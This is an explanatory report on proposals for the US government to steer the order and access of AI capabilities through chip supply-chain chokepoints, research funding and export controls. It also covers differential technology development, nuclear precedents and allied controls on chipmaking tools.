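# How the US government could steer AI development through supply chains, research funding and export controls

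## What is the proposal, and what are its tools?

Some American policy writers want the US government to steer the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Steering means deliberately influencing the order in which developers build AI capabilities and who can use them, rather than speeding AI up or slowing it down overall. A capability is something an AI system can do, such as finding flaws in software or designing proteins. The government would use three tools: the country's strong position in the AI chip supply chain, federal research funding, and export controls, which are the rules on what goods, software and technical knowledge may go to foreign countries and foreign persons. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, makes the case for steering in its foreword to *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of project proposals, but calls it "shaping".

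The proposal concerns the order in which AI capabilities are developed and who has access to them once they exist. For example, an AI system that can find security flaws in a program can help an attacker break in or help the owner repair the program. Under the proposal, the government would pay for the repair tool and help utilities and hospitals install it before anyone had built a good attack tool. A developer might also give hospitals a model that is unusually good at finding flaws a month before releasing it to the public, so that the hospitals can fix their systems in time. Organisations that receive a powerful model before the general public, or instead of it, are called trusted partners.

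IFP wants the government to use export controls to delay a rival temporarily and to support public research during the delay. On its own, a research grant can speed up the development of a capability without determining who may use it. A ban on selling chips to a country limits what people there can build or run, but American developers still choose what to build first.

### How developers make a model and how people use it

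A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It starts as a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, which at first are random. During training, the developer's computers give the function a piece of text, have it predict what comes next, measure the error, and change each number slightly to make the error smaller. They repeat this an enormous number of times over weeks or months, then train the model further on tasks such as writing code. The finished numbers, called the model's weights, fit in a set of computer files.

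To run the model, a computer loads the weights and uses them to calculate a reply to what the user has typed. Training and running a model both need computing power, or compute, which comes mainly from specialised chips. The usual chip is the graphics processing unit (GPU). *AI Export Controls*, a law review note (Cremean, 2025), explains that GPUs suit this work because they can carry out many calculations in parallel. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of these chips working together. A single reply takes far fewer, but a popular model answers so many people that running it can also fill whole data centres.

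A developer has much less control over a model when others hold its weights than when they only use it over a network. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run a copy privately and alter it, and the developer cannot take it back. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. With remote access, the weights stay in the developer's data centre, and users send questions over the internet and get answers. The developer can refuse a customer or shut the service off. In June 2026, a US government order took two models of the AI company Anthropic offline worldwide, which would have been impossible had the weights been public.

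A company can likewise buy chips and install them at home, or rent time on chips that stay in someone else's data centre, perhaps in another country.

### The three levers

The table shows what each lever acts on and who holds it.

| Lever | What it acts on | Who holds it | Main law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain position | Chips, chipmaking machines and the firms that make them, including some firms abroad | The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in the Commerce Department; the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), under the Treasury's chairmanship | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA); section 721 of the Defense Production Act |
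| Research money | The projects that universities, laboratories and companies take up | The National Science Foundation (NSF), the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and other agencies, with budgets from Congress | Yearly spending acts and each agency's founding law |
| Export controls | The sale or transfer of chips, software and technical knowledge to foreign countries and persons | BIS | ECRA and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) |

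The US government needs a law to turn the country's position in the supply chain into leverage. The important positions are chokepoints, which are stages with so few suppliers that a government with power over those suppliers can cut others off. The US uses its chokepoints mostly through export law, which is why BIS appears twice in the table. It can also act through CFIUS, which reviews foreign investments in American companies. On CFIUS's advice, the president can block an investment, as President Trump did in 2017 with a Chinese-backed bid for the chip maker Lattice Semiconductor.

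The government's influence over the research it funds depends on which agency spends the money. *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021), a review from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then at Oxford, contrasts two agencies. At the NSF, which had about $8.1 billion in 2019, outside experts judge each application on its merits and its benefits to society. NSF managers have little room to overrule them, and researchers have full responsibility for their projects once they receive the money. At DARPA, which had $3.4 billion that year, managers are responsible for influencing the technical direction of each project. They set milestones in advance, check progress against them and stay in regular contact with the researchers. The Defense Department can have even more influence when it buys a system, because the contract specifies what the system must be able to do.

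### How an export licence works

The State Department controls weapons exports under the Arms Export Control Act. The Commerce Department controls exports of dual-use items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, under the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA). AI chips and most commercial AI software are dual-use items. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the detailed rules, called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

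An exporter first looks the item up on the Commerce Control List, where each controlled item falls under a classification number. The number and the destination together determine whether the sale needs a licence from BIS, though some sales qualify for an exception. An unlisted item can also need a licence if the exporter knows or has reason to know that the buyer is prohibited or will put the item to a prohibited use. Lawyers call these rules catch-all controls, and Cremean points out that they cover AI products for which BIS has written no specific rule.

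The exporter then applies through an online system. For AI chips, BIS requires the application to state the shipment's total processing performance (TPP), added up across all its chips. TPP is the measure of chip computing power that US export rules use to determine which chips need a licence.

BIS judges the application under a review policy announced beforehand. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses the licence unless the applicant can show a strong reason to grant it. Under case-by-case review, BIS weighs each sale on its facts, without that presumption. BIS can switch between these policies without changing the licence requirement itself. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 chip, its equivalents and some weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for sales to China and Macau.

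Export licence requirements depend on the buyer's headquarters as well as the destination of the goods. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a sale of advanced computing items needs a licence if the buyer, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China. A sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needs a licence. The requirement dates from November 2023.

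A firm can be fined for a mistake even if it meant no harm. BIS fined FedEx for carrying packages that contained restricted items. FedEx sued, arguing that the rules made it police the contents of its packages on an almost unlimited scale. It lost in the trial court and again on appeal in 2022.

ECRA also tells the government when to hold back. Officials may use export controls only after full consideration of the effect on the American economy, and only to the extent necessary for the law's security and foreign policy aims. For "emerging and foundational" technologies, a category that the act leaves undefined and that Cremean takes to include AI, they must consider three things before adding a control:

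- how far foreign countries have developed the technology themselves;
- what the control would do to its development in the United States;
- how well the control would limit its spread abroad.

### Rules that extend the reach of a licence

Four further devices come up constantly in disputes over AI.

The Entity List names foreign companies, organisations and other parties that need special permission to receive American goods. BIS adds a name when it has "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the party has acted, or may well act, against US national security or foreign policy interests. Sellers then need a licence for the items the entry specifies, and many applications face a presumption of denial. The government first published the list in 1997 to warn exporters about buyers diverting goods to weapons of mass destruction programmes. Its use has since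 widened. Cremean, drawing on a Carnegie Endowment study, counts 130 entries for Chinese companies with military affiliations in 2018 and 532 in 2022.

A deemed export occurs when a company shares controlled technology or source code (the version of a program that people write and read) with a foreign person in the United States. The law treats this as an export to that person's home country. The definition in BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* excludes object code, the version that a machine runs. BIS's *Deemed exports* explains that the rule does not apply to naturalised citizens or permanent residents. Many researchers at AI companies are foreign nationals, so a company may need an export licence to share some of its work with its own staff.

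The foreign direct product rule extends US export law to goods that other countries make. Ordinarily, a foreign product falls under that law only if American parts make up more than a set share of it, usually 25 percent. The foreign direct product rule can apply to a product with no American parts at all. Suppose a factory in Taiwan makes a chip. BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024) sets out the test as a sequence:

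1. Did the maker use American technology or software of a specified kind, or a factory or major piece of equipment that is itself a direct product of such technology?
2. Is the chip of a type that the rule covers?
3. Is it going to a country, buyer or use that the rule covers?

If each answer is yes, the chip is subject to US rules, and the Taiwanese firm may need a licence from Washington to ship it. Testing machines can count as major equipment, so the first condition is easier to meet than it may look. The rule has several versions, each with its own products and destinations. Under a 2020 version, the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei needed US permission to import chip-related technology that other firms had made with American software.

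An is-informed letter immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company. The letter is private, whereas a new regulation normally appears in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and applies to everybody. Miller & Chevalier, a law firm that advises exporters, explains that a senior BIS official or a delegate tells the recipient that certain sales carry an unacceptable risk, and the recipient then needs BIS's approval for them. The firm adds that BIS has used such letters increasingly in recent years. Outsiders may hear of one only if the recipient tells them. Something close to this happened in April 2025, when the government told the chip designers Nvidia and AMD that they now needed licences to sell certain chips to China. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia, AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025), the companies disclosed the change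 in their filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. Nvidia also reported the government's reason, which was that its H20 chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

### What a review expected in 2021

The GovAI review dates from March 2021, before the large chip controls and ChatGPT, so its value is now historical. Fischer and colleagues examined ten legal powers the government might use on AI and ranked them by how likely the government was to use each for national security. They worked from public documents and conversations with experts, called their rankings subjective, and made no recommendations.

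The review ranked federal research funding first, restrictions on foreign investment second and export controls third. It described all three as "Already in use. Further use likely." It described most of the remaining powers as unlikely to matter outside a crisis. These included the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies to supply goods and services for national defence. A "born secret" rule for AI, modelled on the law that automatically classifies information about making nuclear weapons, ranked last.

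The spending and rules behind the verdict look small today. The White House requested about $1 billion for non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2020, the first year AI had its own line in the president's budget request, and Congress approved about $150 million more. The government was spending $1.5 billion a year on semiconductor research, while American chip companies spent $38.7 billion in 2018. In November 2018, the Commerce Department asked the public about export controls on a long list of AI techniques, from computer vision to machine translation. It received 245 comments, many hostile. By early 2021, the only new control on AI software identified in the review covered a narrow class of programs for analysing geospatial images.

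The government aims described in the review differ somewhat from those of today's proposal. The review predicted that the government would want AI for its own defence agencies, a stronger domestic industry and better information about research, and would want to deny each of these to rivals. It did not list deciding which capabilities should come first as an aim, though it did note that funding could influence the objectives and direction of AI projects.

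It also noted that, among processors useful for AI, the US government then placed its strictest export controls on field-programmable gate arrays, chips that a customer can reconfigure after purchase. GPUs, on which most developers train their models, faced only minimal controls until October 2022.

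## Why would the order of invention matter, and why should Washington set it?

IFP's case for steering has five steps. Fist, Burga and Hwang set them out in August 2025 in *Preparing for Launch*, the foreword to *The Launch Sequence*:

1. AI progress is path-dependent, which means that the capabilities developers build early affect what they and others can do later.
2. Many capabilities have an offensive and a defensive side. AI could help a terrorist design a deadly virus or help a health agency detect one, so the danger depends partly on which use is ready first.
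3. Markets undersupply public goods, which benefit people whether or not they pay. Companies will therefore be slow to build some of the most useful defences and cures.
4. The United States can deny other countries access to advanced AI, and no other strong democracy could take its place.
5. Export controls keep a rival behind only for a time. The government would waste that time if it did not use it to steer.

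The paper also gives a practical reason to think that a government could change the order. AI improves fastest in fields with a lot of training data, such as protein design, or few real-world bottlenecks, such as writing algorithms, so supplying missing data can bring a capability forward. Government agencies and universities hold scientific datasets that AI developers cannot yet use, and releasing them would speed up some fields more than others.

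A company earns little from public goods such as checking other people's scientific studies, testing a medicine that nobody can patent, or doing basic research on the brain. Companies have some reason to stop criminals from misusing their models, but if misuse caused an epidemic, they would bear only a small part of the harm. IFP estimated in 2025 that research on preventing misuse and misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims that their developers did not intend) made up about 2 percent of published AI papers and received roughly $100 million a year.

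Path dependence and market failure are reasons for somebody to influence the order of invention, but not reasons why it should be the US government. The argument for Washington is mostly that it is able to. US private investment in AI in 2024 was more than ten times that of any other country, and in IFP's view only the United States and China can build the technology that everyone else will use. IFP cites China's AI-based mass surveillance as an example of the direction China might take.

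### Where the idea comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this strategy "differential technological development" in 2002. His paper *Existential Risks* defines it as slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". Bostrom thought that nobody can reliably stop a technology that is feasible and has large commercial potential. But governments and funders can still change how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what sequence. In biotechnology, for example, they could pay for vaccines, protective gear and sensors while delaying the development of biological weapons for as long as possible.

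Twenty years later, *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a method for governments, research funders and companies. A funder looks across a set of technologies for chances to reduce a particular risk by changing their relative timing. This requires people to be able to foresee what a technology will do and to change when it arrives, and the paper found that both are sometimes possible. It presented the method as one way to generate policy options, which officials would then weigh by broader standards.

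In the book chapter *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg describes three kinds of technology worth speeding up. Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself, as code locks do on nuclear weapons. Defensive technologies reduce the harm without changing the dangerous technology. Substitutes do the same job with less risk, as solar power does compared with coal. His clearest current example is encryption. A powerful quantum computer would break nearly all the encryption now in use, so researchers are developing replacements before such a computer exists.

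Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave the idea a political purpose in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He called his version d/acc, where "acc" stands for acceleration and "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. He objected to plans that give "a small group of people extreme and opaque power" and trust them to use it well. Better defences would reduce the need for such power. For example, governments have less reason to restrict people during an epidemic if laboratories can make vaccines faster, and the police have less reason to invade people's privacy in pursuit of hackers if computers are more secure.

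IFP says it agrees with Buterin's basic logic, but it relies on a kind of power he distrusts. Buterin warned that the operators of centralised choke points use them to gather information and exclude people. He also asked whether enthusiasm for military technology means betting everything on the future morals of the American government. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, he said that putting all the power into one organisation to make AI safe would create a Big Brother nobody could escape. He has since accepted some restriction himself. Jaupi reported in *Vitalik Calls for "Soft Pause" on AI Development to Mitigate Risks* that he proposed a temporary limit on industrial-scale AI computing.

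IFP criticizes the original idea for considering only the risks of new technologies and neglecting the benefits of getting them sooner. The essay cites grantmaker Jacob Trefethen's list of medical technologies, including vaccines for malaria and for tuberculosis in adults, that would together save around 3.6 million lives a year. The criticism is only partly fair to Bostrom, whose definition covers beneficial technologies in general. It applies better to Sandbrink and colleagues, because their method starts from a specific risk.

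The difference affects what the government would pay for. Under a strategy limited to reducing risks from new technology, a tool that repairs software qualifies, but a malaria vaccine may not. Under IFP's broader version, both qualify, as does almost any useful research that companies neglect. That breadth makes it easier to win support in Congress but gives officials less guidance on what to fund first.

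### Does the order have lasting effects?

Bostrom also proposed the technology completion conjecture, which holds that people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology makes possible, unless research effectively stops. Sandberg points out that this denies path dependence in the long run. If the conjecture is right, a government cannot prevent an offensive capability from arriving, but it can steer development so that a defence is ready when it does.

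The order of invention can matter a great deal. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. Had they come first, he argues, the Americas would have escaped the massive epidemics that European ships brought.

For software, a lead of a few months may be enough if people use that time to deploy defensive tools. A tool that finds and repairs flaws protects a power company only after the company has run it and installed the repairs. IFP expects slow government procurement to delay the repair of old code in critical infrastructure, and recommends fixing the procurement rules before the tools arrive.

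The claim about markets also needs qualifying, because companies do build defences when they own what is at risk or can sell the protection. IFP itself cites Big Sleep, a Google AI agent that searches for security flaws. It found a flaw that only attackers had known about in SQLite, a widely used database program, and developers repaired it in time. A shortage of defences is more likely where the people who need protection cannot pay for it or where volunteers maintain the software.

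Sandberg also argues for public and charitable money in such cases. If ten funders consider a good defensive project and nine wrongly reject it, the tenth can still pay for it. But a single developer who ignores a ban on a dangerous technology can undo the restraint of all the others. This favours speeding up defences over suppressing threats, and it does not require a central authority to choose the order of invention.

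### Cybersecurity and biosecurity

IFP proposes different strategies for different fields. In cybersecurity, attackers and a system's owners can use the same tools to find flaws, and the owners can send out repairs over the internet, so speeding up defensive tools may be enough.

The outlook looks worse in parts of biology. The essay considers a terrorist group that uses AI design tools to make a deadly, highly contagious virus. Researchers can speed up work on defences such as adaptable vaccines and far-UVC lamps, which are meant to kill airborne germs in occupied rooms with ultraviolet light. But the worst pandemics spread much faster than anyone could manufacture these defences and distribute or install them. IFP therefore also favours restricting some biological capabilities. It wants companies that sell custom-made DNA to screen the sequences ordered and verify their customers.

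The contrast between cybersecurity and biology depends on how quickly people can put a defence in place. Some computer systems resemble biology in this respect, since a hospital may be unable to switch off an old machine to update it. IFP's judgement that defence can keep up in cybersecurity is most plausible for software that updates automatically, and much less so for equipment that nobody maintains.

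IFP wants the government to watch for the moment when a dangerous capability first appears in tests or inside an AI company. It calls the time between that moment and wide availability an "adaptation buffer". If a model showed signs that it could help make a biological weapon, the government might stockpile protective equipment and test wastewater for new germs.

Sometimes it is better to wait. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what it should. In 2025, IFP judged that doing this for all critical infrastructure would be extremely expensive, but that AI might suddenly make it affordable. It recommended preparing to act when that happened instead of paying the full price early.

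Officials also need to know which technologies are defensive, but people often disagree. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of a missile shield, which protects a country from attack but may also make it more willing to strike first because it feels safe from retaliation. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who protects his own side and then spreads the disease, although Nielsen thinks vaccines are clearly defensive on balance. In 2002, Bostrom listed surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, while many people see it as a tool of tyranny. Nielsen concludes that funders should regularly re-evaluate what counts as defensive, using independent judgements from different kinds of people. This is an argument against letting one office decide for a government programme.

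### Can anyone predict the right order?

IFP acknowledges that the history of AI is discouraging for planners. The transformer, the design behind almost all frontier models, came out of Google's work on understanding language, which the company pursued to improve search results and sell more advertising. GPUs were developed for video games, which needed the same kind of parallel processing as AI. An official trying to steer AI in 2000 would have had little reason to take an interest in either.

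Military experts make similar mistakes. Sandberg describes how, during the Cold War, Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated his book and used it for the stealth bomber.

IFP replies that uncertainty is a reason to adapt rather than do nothing. It accepts that nobody could have predicted how the transformer and the GPU came about, but better tests of AI systems could reduce other uncertainties, such as what the next models will be able to do. The government would fund a variety of projects and change course as results came in. The essay quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1955 saw no safeguard except "a long sequence of small, correct decisions".

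This reply works for short forecasts but not long ones. Sandberg finds that people can anticipate harm more easily when it follows from a technology's defining features, when improvement is gradual, or when the technology spreads slowly. An official who sees models getting steadily better at finding software flaws can reasonably prepare for the next generation, but that trend doesn't help predict which chip design or branch of mathematics will matter in twenty years. Even short forecasts can go wrong. Researchers can predict how much a model's average error will fall as they add compute and data, but IFP notes that the specific capabilities that come with the improvement have often surprised them.

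Another difficulty is that training a general-purpose model to program better also makes it better at finding, repairing and exploiting software flaws, so there is no separate defensive capability to develop first. Sandberg says that differential technology development is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies, because their effects are hard to predict and often mix good and bad.

Bostrom anticipated part of this problem. He called developments that advance offence and defence equally "neutral" for security, unless they are made by countries "we identify as responsible", which they help stay ahead of potential enemies. This exception preserves the strategy but turns steering back into a race for the lead.

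Despite this objection, a government can influence two things. One is specialised work, such as models trained on biological data, where the choice of data still affects what a system can do. The other is who gets a finished general-purpose model first, and whether defenders have the software, staff and money to use it. Early access can let trusted partners fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them, even though the same model can help with both. For the most powerful models, then, the case for steering depends more on access than on the order of research.

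### How far does the nuclear precedent carry over?

IFP gives three cases in which the United States changed the course of a technology. Two, the Human Genome Project and the Covid vaccine programme Operation Warp Speed, were meant to speed up development. The third is the attempt to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. President Roosevelt classified all research on nuclear fission in 1942, the Manhattan Project then brought the work under central control, and after the war the United States tried to keep other countries from building a bomb.

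Nuclear weapons spread more slowly than most experts expected. In 1960 John F. Kennedy, then a senator, warned that 10, 15 or 20 nations might have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. Only France and China built nuclear weapons in those years, and IFP counts four more countries since. IFP attributes the slow spread to decades of work by American and allied statesmen.

Sandberg's survey of past bans helps explain the result. Bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority decides and enforces. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to watch, when the rewards are high, and when many parties are involved. Governments could not keep the general principles of the nuclear bomb secret, but they could restrict the raw materials, processes and key components. Sandberg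 thinks political pressure contributed more than legal rules did.

He also describes how the US government used export controls in the 1990s to limit the spread of strong encryption, and largely failed because people could easily carry or send the code across borders. Frontier AI has something in common with both cases.

| | Nuclear weapons | Strong encryption in the 1990s | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
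| What it takes to make | Rare material and costly special plants | A programmer and an ordinary computer | Many thousands of specialised chips, to train a model |
| Ease of copying the result | Each weapon needs its own material | Anyone can copy the code | Anyone with the weights can copy the model, but needs compute to run it |
| Who wants it | Some governments | Businesses and internet users | Governments, businesses and the public |

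The nuclear precedent therefore supports controls on chips and data centres better than controls on finished models. It is a weaker guide to demand, because companies all over the world want capable AI and will pay someone to supply it, while most never wanted a bomb. Washington also tried to keep nuclear weapons from spreading at all, whereas IFP expects export controls on AI to work only for a while.

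A control that works only for a while can still be useful. Nielsen compares bans to the locks on a house, which will not stop a determined burglar but are still worth having. He thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. His example of a lasting obstacle is ASML's effective monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing chip patterns. A competitor might need well over a decade to match them.

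### What else could the United States do with its lead?

IFP argues last that the country would waste its lead if it did not steer AI development. This assumes that there is a lead, that public money can change what developers build, and that steering is the best use of the time the lead provides. IFP concedes that almost any proposal looks small beside private spending on AI. Someone who accepts that the order of invention matters may still prefer one of four other policies.

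- Deny China above all. Supporters of this policy say that a government which uses AI to watch its own citizens must not lead in the technology, and that advanced chips sold to China strengthen its army and its surveillance. The United States should therefore close the gaps in its export controls before it worries about which capabilities American companies build first.
- Sell the American stack widely, meaning chips, cloud services and models together. Its supporters say that other countries will build on whatever they can buy, so if American companies do not supply them, Chinese companies will, and the United States will lose both the income and the influence.
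 Wide sales would make American technology the world's standard and pay for the research that keeps it ahead.
- Leave it to firms and markets. The investor Marc Andreessen took this side in the 2023 manifesto that prompted Buterin's essay, arguing that markets and capitalism will build the technology that gives humanity a much brighter future. People who agree with him say that officials cannot know which inventions will matter, and that delay has victims too.
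- Negotiate limits with China. Supporters say that neither country can make itself safe by racing, so the two should agree on restrictions that each can check. Bostrom made a general argument of this kind in 2002, when he advised governments to move gradually from unilateral strength towards an international security system that could prevent arms races.

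## What does the United States control in the AI supply chain?

American companies lead the world in AI chip design, chip design software, cloud computing and frontier models, but they make few of the chips themselves. One company in Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines supplied only by one Dutch company, and South Korean companies make much of the memory. The US government can regulate some stages directly. To control the others, it needs an ally's agreement or a rule that applies to companies abroad, such as the foreign direct product rule.

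### The stages of the chain

A chip designer such as Nvidia designs a chip using electronic design automation software. It sends the design to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. In the foundry's factory, or fab, lithography machines use light to print tiny circuit patterns on discs of silicon. Other machines add thin layers of material, etch parts of them away, clean the disc and inspect the result. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that move data quickly. Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory in one unit. Cloud companies install thousands of these units in data centres, where developers train and run models.

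| Stage | Leading firms | American or allied | How concentrated it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | American, though Siemens EDA has a German owner | Three main suppliers |
| Chip design | Nvidia | American | Over 90% of data-centre GPUs (2021–2023) |
| Lithography | ASML | Allied (Netherlands) | 100% of the most advanced machines |
| Other chipmaking tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA; Tokyo Electron | American; allied (Japan) | A few large suppliers |
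| Fabrication | TSMC; Samsung | Allied (Taiwan; South Korea) | About 90% and 10% of advanced contract chipmaking (2020) |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung; Micron | Allied (South Korea); American | Three major suppliers |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Allied (Taiwan) | TSMC's lines are a worldwide bottleneck |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | American | A few large providers |
| Frontier models | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | American | Tens of organisations worldwide (2024) |

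The percentages come from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) and are several years old, but the leading firms have not changed. A 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party named the same toolmakers and design-software companies. It also cited IFP's estimate that the United States and its partners made about 3,090 times as much HBM as China in 2025. IFP expected the ratio to fall to 70 in 2026 because China was starting from almost nothing.

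The United States also buys from suppliers at chokepoints its allies control. All three major HBM suppliers warned that demand in 2026 would exceed supply, and the committee cites reports that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta pressed Micron for as much memory as it could deliver at any price. In *Supply chain*, an Atlantic Council brief, Brackett (2026) treats the concentration of chipmaking in a few companies and places as a danger to the United States and says early policy measures are far from removing it.

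American companies have less control over models than over chips. A customer who cannot get an American model can download a Chinese one, and Brackett reports that downloads of Chinese models on the sharing platform Hugging Face overtook those of American models in 2025. Competitors can also imitate a model by training their own on its answers, which is called distillation. According to the House committee, Anthropic found that three Chinese companies had done this through 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

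### Why compute is easier to control than data or algorithms

Sastry and colleagues compare compute with a developer's other inputs (data, algorithms and skilled people) and with the finished model, rating each on four properties.

| | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Made by few suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
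| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Skilled people | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

Compute is detectable because training a frontier model takes a large building and a lot of electricity. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which Amazon announced in 2023, would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling.

Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and a chip running one job cannot run another at the same time. But once someone publishes a dataset or an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. In the 1970s, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

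Officials can also count chips and measure their speed, but they have no good measure of a researcher's talent, and civil liberties rightly limit how far officials may control people.

According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), many steps in the AI chip supply chain have between one and three manufacturers worldwide, compared with between 6 and 59 for each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls.

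These ratings apply to large quantities of compute. A satellite can find a data centre, but a government would need reports from the owner to learn what its chips are calculating, and such reports raise privacy concerns. Sastry and colleagues also warn that developers may learn to spread training across many smaller sites, and that some specialised models could be dangerous despite needing little compute. Running one copy of a finished frontier model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, so control over compute does little to stop small-scale use once the weights are public.

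The paper says governments could use control over compute to see who is building advanced AI, enforce rules, and allocate compute to influence who builds which systems and when. Allocation is close to what IFP means by steering. But chips do not determine what people build with them, so a government would have to attach conditions to their use or give compute to particular projects.

### How control of a hub becomes power

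*Weaponized interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how a government can use its position in a global network to gain power over other countries. Money, goods and information tend to flow through a few hubs. A government with authority over a hub can cut an adversary off from the network (the "chokepoint effect"). It can also collect information about what passes through (the "panopticon effect", named after a prison design in which a guard can watch every cell).

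To use these effects, a government needs legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions, meaning laws and agencies, to exercise it. Farrell and Newman tested this on the internet and on SWIFT, the system through which banks send each other payment instructions, because US jurisdiction and institutions differ between the two. SWIFT is headquartered in Belgium, and it cut off Iranian banks in 2012 under European Union law, after US pressure.

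For AI chips, the United States meets the first condition directly for its own companies and indirectly for many foreign ones through the foreign direct product rule. Export licensing meets the second condition for physical goods. The chokepoint effect is strongest when buyers need to make repeated purchases. Belfield argues that countries cannot usefully stockpile advanced AI chips, because new generations make them out of date within years or even months. Chipmaking machines stay useful for longer, and Chinese companies have stockpiled them.

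The panopticon effect is weaker for chips than for bank payments. Every SWIFT payment message passes through the hub, but a chip leaves its maker's control once it is sold. Even foundries, which see every order, may not know who the real customer is. In October 2024, researchers found a component made by TSMC inside an AI processor from Huawei, which had been under a strict US export ban since 2020. According to the House committee, TSMC had made nearly three million of these components for Sophgo, a Chinese design company that ordered them as its own products and diverted them to Huawei. American officials also struggle to check on chipmaking machines inside China, because they must travel under escort and get permission from the Chinese authorities for each visit, which can take weeks or months.

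Cloud computing resembles SWIFT more closely, since the provider keeps the chips and can cut a customer off at any time. The United States has the cloud companies but no rule restricting remote access to their chips. In *AI and the American Dream*, his June testimony to a Senate committee, Feith (2026) said that the Biden administration issued such a restriction in its last days and that the Trump administration undid it without replacing it.

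### Allied controls on chipmaking tools

ASML's most advanced machines print chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. In 2019, under heavy American pressure, the Dutch government blocked the first sale of one to China, and the ban has held. Feith calls this the clearest example of export controls working. The House committee also considers the ban a success, and both say that China still cannot make the most advanced chips at scale. Both favour tighter controls, but the result is easy to believe because China never had a working stock of these machines.

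The United States and its allies restricted sales of only some models of the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and sales to only some Chinese fabs, but most other Chinese factories could still buy DUV machines. China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024, according to the House committee. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts Chinese purchases between 2024 and early 2026 at more than $13 billion, and the number of machines now in Chinese fabs at more than 300. Engineers can expose the same piece of silicon several times to print finer patterns than a DUV machine was built for. This costs more and spoils more chips, but it lets Huawei produce its Ascend AI processors.

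Controls on named fabs also tend to come late. The House committee cites a report that Huali Microelectronics, a Chinese chipmaker, was preparing an advanced production line in Shanghai while neither the United States nor its allies restricted sales to that fab. The fab may have all the machines it needs before any restrictions apply. Feith adds that Dutch and Japanese companies still sell China tools, components and servicing, and that American toolmakers export from offshore sites to get around US rules. The administration's talks with the allies had produced no results by June 2026.

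The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in April 2026, would give allied governments 150 days to adopt restrictions on chipmaking tools comparable to those of the United States, with a possible extension of up to 90 days. If they did not, and further delay would seriously harm US national security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict certain foreign-made tools itself. The bill also covers repairs, software updates and other services for machines at designated Chinese fabs. Zhang (2026) reported in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* that its supporters expected to attach it to the yearly defence bill. The MATCH Act was not yet law in late November.

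The Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 25 November, during a visit to Beijing, Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said the Dutch aim was to stop the act from passing. ASML made 29.1 percent of its sales in China in 2025 and expects about 20 percent in 2026. IO+ reports that up to $9 billion of sales could be at risk. It also reports that Dutch critics find it unfair for Washington to ask ASML to give up Chinese customers while letting Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds.

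ASML could also find it impossible to obey both governments. According to IO+, Chinese decrees from 2026 let Beijing severely punish foreign firms that abandon a contract to obey another country's sanctions.

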